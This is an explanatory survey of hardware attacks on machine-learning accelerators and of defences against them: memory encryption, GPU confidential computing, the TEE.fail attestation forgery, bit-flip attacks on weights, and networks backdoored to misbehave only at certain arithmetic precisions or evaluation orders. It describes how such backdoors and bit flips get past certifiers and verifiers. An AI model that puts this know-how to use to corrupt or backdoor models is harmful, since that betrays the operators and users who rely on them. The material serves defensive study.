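AES is a standard cipher, and ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If this part of the pad is 10100110, the chip writes 10010101 to memory. It also writes a tag, a short code that it calculates with a secret key from the encrypted data, the address and the version number.

To read the weight, the chip makes the same pad again and XORs it with 10010101 to recover 00110011. It can prepare the pad while it waits for the memory, so decryption adds little delay. It then recalculates the tag and raises an alarm if the result differs from the stored tag.

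| What the attacker does | Encryption only | Encryption and a tag | Encryption, a tag and a trusted version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the data | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Changes some bits | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Puts old data back | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |

Encryption alone doesn't prevent an attacker from making precise changes to a model's weights. If an attacker flips the first bit of the encrypted weight 10010101, the chip decrypts the result to 10110011, which is −77. This flips the weight's sign bit, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key or the weight. Some other encryption modes turn any change into 16 random bytes, which gives the attacker less control but can still ruin a model. With a 64-bit authentication tag, an attacker who doesn't know the key has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing the tag that matches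 a change.

An attacker can replace data with an older version without causing a tag mismatch. Suppose a company corrects a dangerous error in a model, and the version number of the weights goes from 7 to 8. An attacker who saved the old encrypted weights and their tags can put both back, and the tags will match because they are genuine. The chip can detect this only if it has a record that the current version is 8. If that record is also in off-chip memory, the attacker can restore the old number too. General-purpose processors prevent this with a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and keep the top hash on the chip.

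The version number also prevents the chip from using the same pad twice. If the chip reused a pad, an attacker could XOR the two encrypted values to cancel out the pad and get the XOR of the two original values.

Even with all three protections, memory addresses remain visible, so an attacker can study a model's access patterns. The chip also has to decrypt data before computing on it, so power measurements can reveal weights unless the designer adds a defence such as masking.

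### Why neural networks make this cheaper

A general-purpose processor can't predict which addresses a program will write to, so it needs a separate version number for each small block of memory. According to Hua and colleagues, Intel's SGX, an early TEE, used a 56-bit number for every 64 bytes, which added 11 percent to storage and memory traffic. A 16-gigabyte model would need 1.75 gigabytes of version numbers, not counting the tags and the tree.

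A neural network's memory use is much more regular. The chip writes the weights once, when it loads the model, and usually writes each layer's output once per input. The chip can therefore use one version number for all the weights and another for a whole layer's output. *GuardNN* (2020) uses this method for layer outputs. Blocks can safely share a version number because the counter also contains the address, so every block still gets a different pad.

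*MgX* calculates the version numbers from two counts, one for inputs and one for models. Both counts stay on the chip, where an attacker with access only to the memory can't change them, so the tree is unnecessary. The tags remain in memory, but each can cover more data. Increasing the data covered by an 8-byte tag from 64 to 512 bytes reduces the storage overhead from 12.5 to 1.6 percent.

Hua and colleagues applied *MgX* to an open-source accelerator design from Xilinx. *MgX* slowed training and inference by less than 1 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent for general-purpose protection.

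Faster memory makes it harder to keep encryption overhead low. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) points out that an AES circuit processes only 128 bits at a time. A circuit that finishes one 128-bit block per cycle at 1 gigahertz can encrypt 16 gigabytes a second. Keeping up with one current stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at 2,048 gigabytes a second, would take 128 of these circuits, and a chip with eight stacks would need 1,024. Lee and colleagues warn that running so many in parallel would use a lot of chip area and energy.

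### When tags and tiles don't line up

An accelerator processes a large layer in pieces called tiles. To check a tag, it has to read all the data the tag covers, even if it needs only part of that data.

Suppose one layer writes an 8-by-8 output, and the next layer needs a 5-by-5 tile of it. If the first layer made one tag for each 4-by-4 block, the tile overlaps all four blocks, so the chip has to read all 64 values to use 25. Smaller blocks reduce the unnecessary reads but need more tags. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which blocks of two values cut the reads to 30 but require 15 tags.

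Designers can reduce the waste by choosing the tiles and the tagged blocks together. Lee and colleagues cite work in which this improved an accelerator's performance by up to 33 percent.

Xuan and colleagues propose Seculor, which divides the data along the tile boundaries of both the layer that writes it and the layer that reads it. It combines all of a layer's tags with XOR and stores only the combined tag. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the next layer can read the pieces in a different order than the first layer wrote them. The chip starts calculating before it has checked the tag, and discards the layer's results if the check fails.

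In simulations, Seculor cut running time by 24.1 percent for AlexNet, 51.2 percent for ResNet-18 and 87.1 percent for MobileNetV2, compared with a system that uses one tag per tile. All three are image classifiers whose tiles overlap. Fully connected layers would benefit less because their tiles don't overlap. A language model whose inputs vary in length might need new boundaries while it runs.

Xuan and colleagues' simulations showed much higher overheads than those reported for *MgX*. On the largest chip they simulated, the overhead for AlexNet was 7.76 times with one tag per tile and 1.61 times with Seculor. The overhead of memory protection therefore depends heavily on the accelerator, and the 1 percent figure doesn't apply to every design.

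### How NVIDIA's confidential computing works

NVIDIA avoids most of the overhead of memory encryption by leaving the GPU's own memory unencrypted. Its confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100, protects data on its way to the GPU and blocks the host from reading it once it is in GPU memory.

The mode also needs a CPU with a compatible TEE. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and a similar system from Arm. These let a customer run a confidential virtual machine, which the host's administrator cannot read or alter through software.

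Much of NVIDIA's design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by monitoring the software around an H100. When the GPU starts, its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. In confidential mode, the GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. In a scan of the register space, only 0.02 percent of reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 7.94 percent in normal mode.

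The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

For attestation, NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to make a signing key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the customer's software sends a random number, which the GPU includes in a signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains 64 records with hashes of components such as the firmware and its settings.

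The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate and that NVIDIA has not revoked any certificate in between. It then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published reference values. If everything matches, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU copies the data, checks its tag and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. A counter on each channel makes it possible to detect old messages that an attacker resends. The GPU then computes on the decrypted data and encrypts the results before returning them.

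| Part of the system | Protection |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine's memory | The CPU encrypts it |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Encryption and tags for the data, but some command details are visible |
| NVLink between GPUs | Encryption on the Blackwell systems tested |
| HBM in the GPU package | Access control, without encryption |
| GPU's arithmetic circuits | None, because the design trusts them |

NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the HBM, an attack that Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Gu and colleagues also explain that the GPU needs its data in plain form to process it, which agrees with what Jain and colleagues reported about HBM. Without encryption, HBM has no cryptographic tags either, so detecting bit flips is left to ECC. Some descriptions of the technology nevertheless suggest that it encrypts this memory. Asad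 and Grunseid (2026), for example, write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not examine security.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the traffic between the CPU and GPU. The host could see details of the commands, though not their contents, and could alter the markers that show which commands are waiting. This might let an attacker repeat, reorder or skip commands. The time some transfers took also revealed their rough size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the command details too.

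### What it costs in practice

Asad and Grunseid measured the cost on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, running each workload with confidential computing on and off.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
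| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

With confidential computing on, arithmetic and reads from the unencrypted HBM ran at full speed. Most of the slowdown came from communication. Starting a kernel on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, because the command had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a test program that started about 181 kernels per decoding step, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as a single command reduced the overhead of confidential computing to 4 percent.

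Encrypted transfers from the host ran at about 10 gigabytes a second, so a 16-gigabyte model would take about 1.6 seconds to load, but a server does this only once. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it accounted for the slowdown in training.

Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is practical. They changed only the confidential computing settings between runs, and they cite similar results from NVIDIA. They did not measure how long attestation or virtual machine startup takes.

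### The TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge its attestation. The attack uses a device that sits between the server's memory module and its motherboard and records the traffic. The device cost less than 1,000 dollars in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of 170,000 dollars for such equipment. The attacker must also control the host's operating system to steer the right data through the monitored memory module.

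The memory was encrypted without a version number, so the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. Intel's original SGX had used version numbers, but newer server TEEs dropped them, along with integrity protection, to cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Researchers recovered a signing key by watching which encrypted table entries a CPU read. When the CPU signs a message, it builds a table of numbers and repeatedly looks up entries in it, and a secret number determines which entry comes next. The researchers had learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, so they could tell which one the CPU was reading. If a table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals four bits of the secret number.

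On a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers extracted the key used to certify its attestations, which let them forge SGX and TDX attestations that passed Intel's checks. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide the memory bus from a probe.

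The researchers obtained a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking the GPU's encryption or stealing its signing key. A customer would have seen valid attestations for both the CPU and the GPU while the program ran unprotected. The random number in the GPU's report doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forward it to the other GPU and get a fresh reply. The customer relies on software in the CPU's TEE to confirm that the GPU is in the same machine, so a forged CPU attestation removes that assurance.

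### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them an update could not change how existing CPUs encrypt memory. AMD plans no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

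Some newer Intel Xeons have an optional mode that adds integrity protection, which Intel recommends as a defense against a related attack, Battering RAM. The mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, because an attacker who only reads the memory makes no change for it to detect.

The danger depends mainly on who has physical access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes. It adds that an outsider would struggle to install the device at a large cloud company, because these companies have guards and biometric locks. The risk is much greater on networks that let anyone rent out a server, because the server's owner may be the attacker.

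### Proving where the hardware is

Later proposals are meant to tie the GPU more closely to a particular machine or operator. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the CPU includes the GPU's report in its own signed statement, and the machine repeats the process about every 72 minutes. This makes it harder to combine reports from different computers. But an attacker who can forge the CPU's statement can include another GPU's report in it, so the method does not fix the weakness that TEE.fail exposed.

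Intel has proposed that operators sign a statement identifying the CPUs they control. A customer could then reject a machine that is supposedly in a trusted datacentre but lacks the operator's signature. The scheme is optional, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that its software was not yet available. Rezabek (2026) describes a similar division of trust, in which the cloud provider is responsible for physical security and for issuing correct certificates but cannot read the customer's data through software.

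*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences to recognise a particular GPU and link it to a place on the network. The method needs no key from the manufacturer and is intended for ordinary GPUs as well as datacentre ones.

### Why a valid attestation can accompany a wrong answer

Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, not whether the hardware later ran it correctly. If a voltage glitch makes a multiplier return 14 instead of 15, the firmware has not changed, so its hash still matches even if the attestation is repeated. The GPU would then encrypt the wrong answer and attach a valid authentication tag, because the error happened before it calculated the tag.

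A chip with a hardware trojan could pass attestation because it would have a genuine identity key and run genuine firmware, and the measurements would not include the extra circuit. NVIDIA's GPU attestation report covers firmware and settings but not the customer's weights, so the customer has to check the model file separately.

An encryption circuit can help detect some faults in the rest of the chip. Lee and colleagues describe a design that repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a known value. Ciphers are very sensitive to errors, so a glitch that affects the whole chip will probably change the value. In tests, the circuit detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches, and added 5.9 percent to the chip's area. It would miss a fault caused by a laser that hits one multiplier without disturbing the detector.

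A customer can also recalculate a random sample of answers on another machine. Like inspecting a sample of chips for trojans, this works best when the tampering is widespread. Checking 1 percent of answers has a 63 percent chance of revealing an attack that corrupts 100 of them, but only a 1 percent chance of revealing one that corrupts a single answer. For decisions where one error could be disastrous, the customer would have to check every answer.

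## Why defences built for software models do not carry over to hardware

Most defences for machine-learning models come from research on software attacks. They depend on assumptions about the hardware, such as that the chip uses the weights the developer trained or that its arithmetic is exact. A hardware attack can make such an assumption false while the defence still works as designed.

| Attack | What the attacker changes or observes | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Who is affected | Where to look for it |
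|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input | A way to send or alter inputs | One answer | Usually one user | The input |
| Data poisoning | Training examples | A way into the training data | Until retraining | Everyone who uses the model | The training data |
| Model extraction by queries | Ordinary answers | An account | The copy is permanent | The model's owner | Query logs |
| Bit flips in weights | Weights in memory | A program on the same machine, or physical access | Until the server reloads the weights | Everyone that copy serves | The weights in memory |
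| Voltage or clock glitch | A calculation in progress | Physical access, or control of the power or clock | Often one clock cycle | Users with requests running at that moment | Sensors, repeated calculations |
| Power or electromagnetic measurement | The chip's power use or emissions | Usually a probe near the chip | The stolen data stays stolen | The owner or the user | The premises, since the chip behaves normally |
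| Timing of shared hardware | Delays in the attacker's own program | A program on the same machine | The stolen data stays stolen | Neighbouring customers | Unusual neighbouring programs |
| Hardware trojan | The circuit | The supply chain | The life of the chip | Everyone who uses the chip | The chip and its design |

A defender who examines only inputs, training data and query logs would miss all five of the hardware attacks.

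### One changed input and one changed weight

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original input and affects only that input. A bit-flip attack is usually limited in how many bits it flips, but not in how much the flips change the weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 1 by an 8-bit weight of about 0.2, stored as 51. An attacker who can change the input by at most 0.1 can change the product by about 0.02. Flipping the weight's sign bit turns 51 into −77, or about −0.30, which changes the product by about 0.5. The altered weight also affects every later input processed with it.

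In *BDFA*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.96 to 13.94 percent by flipping four bits. They had no training or test data, so they chose the bits using artificial data that matched statistics stored in the model. To do similar damage with adversarial examples, an attacker would have to add noise to most of the images the model received.

### Adversarial training protects one set of weights

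Adversarial training looks for weights *w* that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change to each input:

minimise over *w* the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), *y*), where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Adversarial training covers many input changes *δ* but produces a single set of weights. After a bit flip in those weights, the chip runs a slightly different network that has not been trained to resist attacks.

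In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the protection from adversarial training survives bit flips. They trained four small image classifiers with TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, then searched for bit flips that would reduce robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. Their robustness score measures how far the most likely class leads the runner-up, relative to the size of the input.

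| Model | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Robustness without TRADES | Robustness with TRADES | With TRADES, after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3 | 30 | 99.1% → 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2 | 49 | 89.4% → 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5 | 71 | 79.8% → 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet | 101 | 72.6% → 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

The flips removed 81 to 89 percent of the robustness that TRADES had added, leaving all four models a little more robust than the versions without TRADES. An owner who tested only ordinary images would see accuracy fall by less than one percentage point and would probably not notice the attack.

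The researchers simulated the flips and assumed the attacker knew all the weights. Their score is also an indirect measure, because it does not count how many adversarial images would fool each model.

### Checks in the wrong place

An input filter examines an image before the accelerator receives it, so it relies on the chip processing the same image with the correct weights. As described earlier, an attacker can add a universal perturbation after the filter has finished. An attacker can also flip a bit in the weights, which the filter cannot detect because the image is unchanged.

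Checking a model file's hash when the server loads it is a good defence against tampering during storage or download. But the accelerator reads a copy of the weights that may stay in memory for weeks, and the hash check cannot detect changes made to that copy after loading, so some systems also calculate checksums of the weights in memory.

A hash also can't show that the publisher is honest. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who takes part in training and releases a model that behaves normally. After the victim deploys the model, the attacker makes it malicious by flipping an average of one bit. The victim's file would match the published hash because the attacker prepared the original.

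Query limits make it harder to copy a model by sending it many queries. They are designed for an attacker who learns only from answers to their own requests, but someone with a probe near the chip can also take measurements while it processes other people's requests. The attacker may not need to measure many requests, since *TPUXtract* identified a model's layers mostly by running test models on the attacker's own equipment. If the attacker owns the device, there may be nobody to enforce a limit.

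Query limits can still slow some physical attacks. At 1,000 queries a day, recording the 20 million traces used in one of the *BarraCUDA* experiments would take about 55 years. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker on a shared GPU can often see only totals, such as memory allocation sizes and counter values. But these totals can help reveal the model's architecture, and query limits don't hide them.

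### When a certificate assumes exact arithmetic

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input up to a certain size will alter the model's answer. This is a stronger defence than adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. However, the proof often assumes exact arithmetic, while chips round their results.

For a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary, the certified distance is

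*R* = |*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

If *w* is (3, 4), *b* is 0 and *x* is (2, 1), then *R* is 10/5, or 2. Any change smaller than 2 leaves the input on the same side of the boundary. But if a program rounds *R* up even slightly, the certificate also covers points on the other side.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such points. They moved an input towards the boundary by almost exactly the certified distance, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. The certificates implied that the attack should never succeed, but it succeeded more than 50 percent of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15 percent of the time on a neural network for handwritten digits.

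The researchers left these models unaltered but measured distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can make a change look smaller than it is. With a stricter measure, the attack succeeded less often but still worked. Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified distance is not a reliable fix, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up.

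Other kinds of certificate have the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved the claims of a verifier, a program that tries to prove a network robust. Randomised smoothing certifies an answer by classifying many noisy copies of the input. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) shows that rounding can undermine this method and proposes a corrected version.

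Most of these failures would do little harm by themselves because they occur at the very edge of the certified region, but an attacker who supplies the model can make the problem much worse.

### Networks that behave differently after verification

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in theory and badly on certain machines. One of them contains a neuron that calculates

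2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Computing (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 1 with 64-bit floating-point numbers but 0 with 32-bit ones, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact 32-bit representation and rounds to 2²⁴. Researchers used this difference to switch on a backdoor in a digit classifier, which was 98.11 percent accurate at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

Other versions detected the order in which the machine added numbers. One was 0.11 percent accurate on a GPU when it processed one image at a time, but 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten together, which an operator might do only to save time.

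The researchers tested eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three backdoors based on the order of addition, but they all detected the easiest of the three. The hardest never activated in the eight software and hardware environments tested, so it reveals a gap in the verifiers but is not yet a practical attack.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues think a reliable verifier would need strong assumptions about the machine that will run the model. If that machine always adds in the same order, the verifier can follow the same order and rounding rules. The researchers did not build such a verifier.

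### How a large constant defeats a certificate

A more recent attack hides the rounding error inside weights that look ordinary to the certifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates based on how quickly a network's scores can change. If the top class's lead over a rival can change by at most *K* per unit of distance, then no input within a distance *ε* can reverse the result as long as

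lead > *K* × *ε*

With a lead of 3, a *K* of 5 and an *ε* of 0.3, the certificate holds because 3 is greater than 1.5.

Murray tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, a search found no certified test image that a small change could move into another class.

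Murray then took the digit classifier, added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and cancelled the addition in the next layer. The change makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, and it leaves *K* the same. In 32-bit arithmetic it causes rounding errors, because numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. Adding a million to 0.1 gives 1,000,000.125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.125 instead of 0.1.

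The alteration reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found that 24 of them were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9 percent of those issued, for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The real numbers may be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

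Murray requires a larger lead, which allows for the worst rounding error anywhere within the certified distance. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per input but approves fewer images, particularly for CIFAR-10. Murray checked the mathematical proofs by computer, but the Python program that ran the tests has no such proof.

Even this certificate assumes that the chip follows the floating-point standard and uses the weights the certifier examined. It covers rounding errors that occur under that standard, but not errors caused by a bit flip or a hardware trojan.

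### Training a model to tolerate bit errors

Some software methods carry over in part. Adversarial training trains a model on altered inputs, and a developer can similarly train a model with altered weights. At each step, the training program flips a small random fraction of the bits in a copy of the weights and penalises the model for mistakes it makes with the damaged copy. If the program flips 0.1 percent of the bits, about 0.8 percent of 8-bit weights contain an error.

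This prepares a model for unreliable memory or low voltage, where errors occur at random. It is much less convincing as protection against an attacker who searches for the most damaging bits, and it did not stop the search that Rakin and colleagues used.

Limiting the range of the weights also helps, especially in floating point. If all the genuine weights lie between −1 and 1, the system can clip any value outside that range to the nearest limit. A flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 then leaves a weight of 1. In 8-bit integers, a flipped weight is still within the layer's normal range, so clipping would not change it.

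Developers can instead train an 8-bit model with smaller weights. If the largest weight is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, a single bit flip can change a weight by at most about 0.1. But if every weight shrinks by the same factor, the error is as large as before relative to the other weights. Limiting the weights helps only if it makes the network spread each decision over more of them.

Restricting the weights further makes attacks harder but does not stop them. *T-BFA* (2020), a study of attacks that make a model misclassify chosen classes, reports that single-bit weights raised the number of bit flips needed about fivefold, while training the weights to cluster roughly doubled it. The attack still succeeded more than 97 percent of the time in both cases. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) also found that clustering raised the number of flips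 needed, as did doubling the width of the network. Needing more flips may hinder attackers more in real memory, where exact bits are hard to flip.

*Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers at several points inside the network, so that the model can produce an output before the data has passed through every layer. The developer trains these classifiers using simulated bit-flipped versions of the main model. This is closer to adversarial training than training with random errors is, because the simulation selects bits by their gradients, as an attacker would.

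### A defence against several kinds of weight change

Attackers can change a model's weights by flipping a few bits, making small changes to many weights, or making coordinated changes to whole groups of weights. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, June 2026) proposes PARDEF, a defence that aims to resist all three.

PARDEF first uses a secret key to reorder and rescale parts of the network without changing its output, which makes the most sensitive weights harder to find. It then stores the weights as 8-bit integers with an error-correcting code and corrects the errors it can when the server loads the model. During inference, it runs the model five times with slightly different random noise in the weights and averages the results. If the two leading classes are close, it runs the model 25 times and takes a vote.

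The table shows how often attacks made a ResNet-32 misclassify CIFAR-10 images that it had previously classified correctly.

| Change to the weights | No defence | PARDEF, attacker adapts to it | PARDEF, attacker adapts to several parts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen bit flips | 82.3% | 40.1% | 48.1% |
| Changes to whole channels (groups of weights) | 93.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Small changes to many weights | 20.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |

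PARDEF clearly reduces the damage, but a model that gets 48 percent of its previously correct answers wrong is not secure. The benefit also varied, and it was slight for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, where small changes to many weights succeeded 24.4 percent of the time with PARDEF and 25.7 percent without it.

*Aegis* did better than PARDEF against ordinary bit-flip attacks, but when Duan and colleagues ran it on the same ResNet-32, it reduced normal accuracy by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 1.26 in the original study. PARDEF reduced the accuracy of the image classifiers in the main tests by 1.6 to 5.3 points. PARDEF usually added less than 10 percent to response time, but an attacker who sent only ambiguous images could make responses up to four times slower.

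PARDEF's main limitation is that Duan and colleagues designed it for changes made to the stored model before loading, and put later changes in memory out of scope. Rowhammer changes the model after loading, when the noise and voting might still help but the error-correcting code has already run.

An ordinary hash would detect almost any change to a stored file but couldn't repair it. PARDEF's code repaired 64 to 70 percent of damaged blocks and detected nearly all the rest. PARDEF does not load a model if it detects damage it can't repair. If each damaged block has a 32 percent chance of being beyond repair, an attack that damages ten blocks has about a 98 percent chance of stopping the model from loading. The defence would then prevent many wrong answers, but the attack would make the model unavailable.

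### Hardware defences miss software attacks too

ECC checks whether memory returns the bits the system stored. An adversarial image passes this check because the memory has stored it correctly. Encryption would protect the image from snooping, and attestation would confirm that the right software was running, but neither would stop the model from misclassifying the image.

However, some hardware can help detect adversarial inputs. Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) propose a system called SAMURAI in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*. Like the BARE-AI system described earlier, which detects bit flips, SAMURAI uses counters in the accelerator to record statistics for each layer. A small detector then uses these statistics to classify the input as adversarial or not. Changes to the input that are too faint for a person to see can still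 alter the statistics.

The researchers report up to 97 percent accuracy for SAMURAI. They tested it on small image classifiers and one attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter the classifier's answer. They also trained the detector on DeepFool images, so the result does not show how well it would detect other attacks, or an attacker who tried to keep the statistics normal. Detection increased running time by about 4 to 26 percent.

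As with BARE-AI, false alarms could be a problem in everyday use. If one input in a thousand is adversarial and the detector correctly classifies 97 percent of both adversarial and ordinary inputs, only about 3 percent of its alarms would be real.

One set of counters could serve both systems, although each kind of attack would need its own training data and tests.

### Are software attacks cheaper and more likely?

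A company with a limited budget might reasonably ignore most hardware attacks if software attacks are easier. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, support part of this argument. They judge that ordinary intrusions are often more practical than gradient-based attacks if the attacker can get into the system. By that standard, many adversarial examples are also too elaborate to be practical.

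Their real-world cases involve software. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that could run an attacker's code when loaded. More turned up in early 2025. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The package collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it.

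Smith and Ingram's hardware examples all come from research papers. None of the Rowhammer, glitching, side-channel or trojan attacks described in earlier sections is a confirmed criminal or state attack on an AI model. The nearest case is the server-management flaw that CISA lists as exploited, but that was a software error in firmware, and the listing does not mention AI.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that these attacks are uncommon, because many would leave little trace. A glitch can disappear without changing the memory, and an operator may blame a flipped bit on radiation. Victims may also have reasons not to disclose an attack.

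Some hardware attacks take little money or time. The device used in TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 in parts, and GPUThor took about a minute on most of the cards tested with ECC off. Getting access is usually the harder part. A software attacker may need only an account or a web page, while a hardware attacker may have to run a program alongside the victim's or get into the building.

Which attack is cheaper also depends on how many wrong answers the attacker wants. Suppose altering one input costs one dollar and preparing a bit-flip attack costs 5,000 dollars. Altering an input is far cheaper for a single wrong answer, but the bit flip costs less per answer if it causes more than 5,000 wrong answers before anyone notices. A service with a million requests a day could reach that number within minutes.

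For most operators, it makes sense to fix software flaws and check downloaded models first. Hardware protection is most worthwhile when strangers can run programs on the same card or handle the device, because they already have the access that other attackers would find hard to get.

### Combining the two

Attackers can also use a software attack to make a hardware attack easier, or the reverse. Another paper titled *SoK*, by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, surveys attacks on systems that combine several AI models and software tools. It ranks attackers by access, from remote users to people with physical control of the machine, and argues that combined attacks can succeed with less access than they seem to require separately.

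A side channel may reveal a model's architecture, which makes the model easier to copy from its answers because the attacker can train a copy with the right structure. Software can also help a hardware attack. A malicious package installed on the victim's machine could mark when each layer starts, which would make timing measurements much easier to interpret.

Bit-flip attacks nearly always use a software search to find the important bits and a hardware fault to change them. The attack by Ghavami, Movi and colleagues on adversarially trained models also adds faint noise to chosen inputs after the flips. The model still classifies ordinary images correctly, so a test on clean data would look normal. An input filter might catch the noise, but whoever set its sensitivity probably assumed that the model could still resist small changes to its input.

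Systems made of several models may be more resistant in some respects, because a later step can check the facts in an earlier answer. Banerjee and colleagues describe, but do not demonstrate, how an attacker might get around this check by replacing the fact-checking software as well as corrupting the model's memory.

Every extra step in an attack also gives the defender another chance to stop it. If an attack needs three independent steps and each works half the time, it succeeds one time in eight. Keeping untrusted packages off the server could stop the attack on the fact-checker even if the operator had no defence against bit flips.
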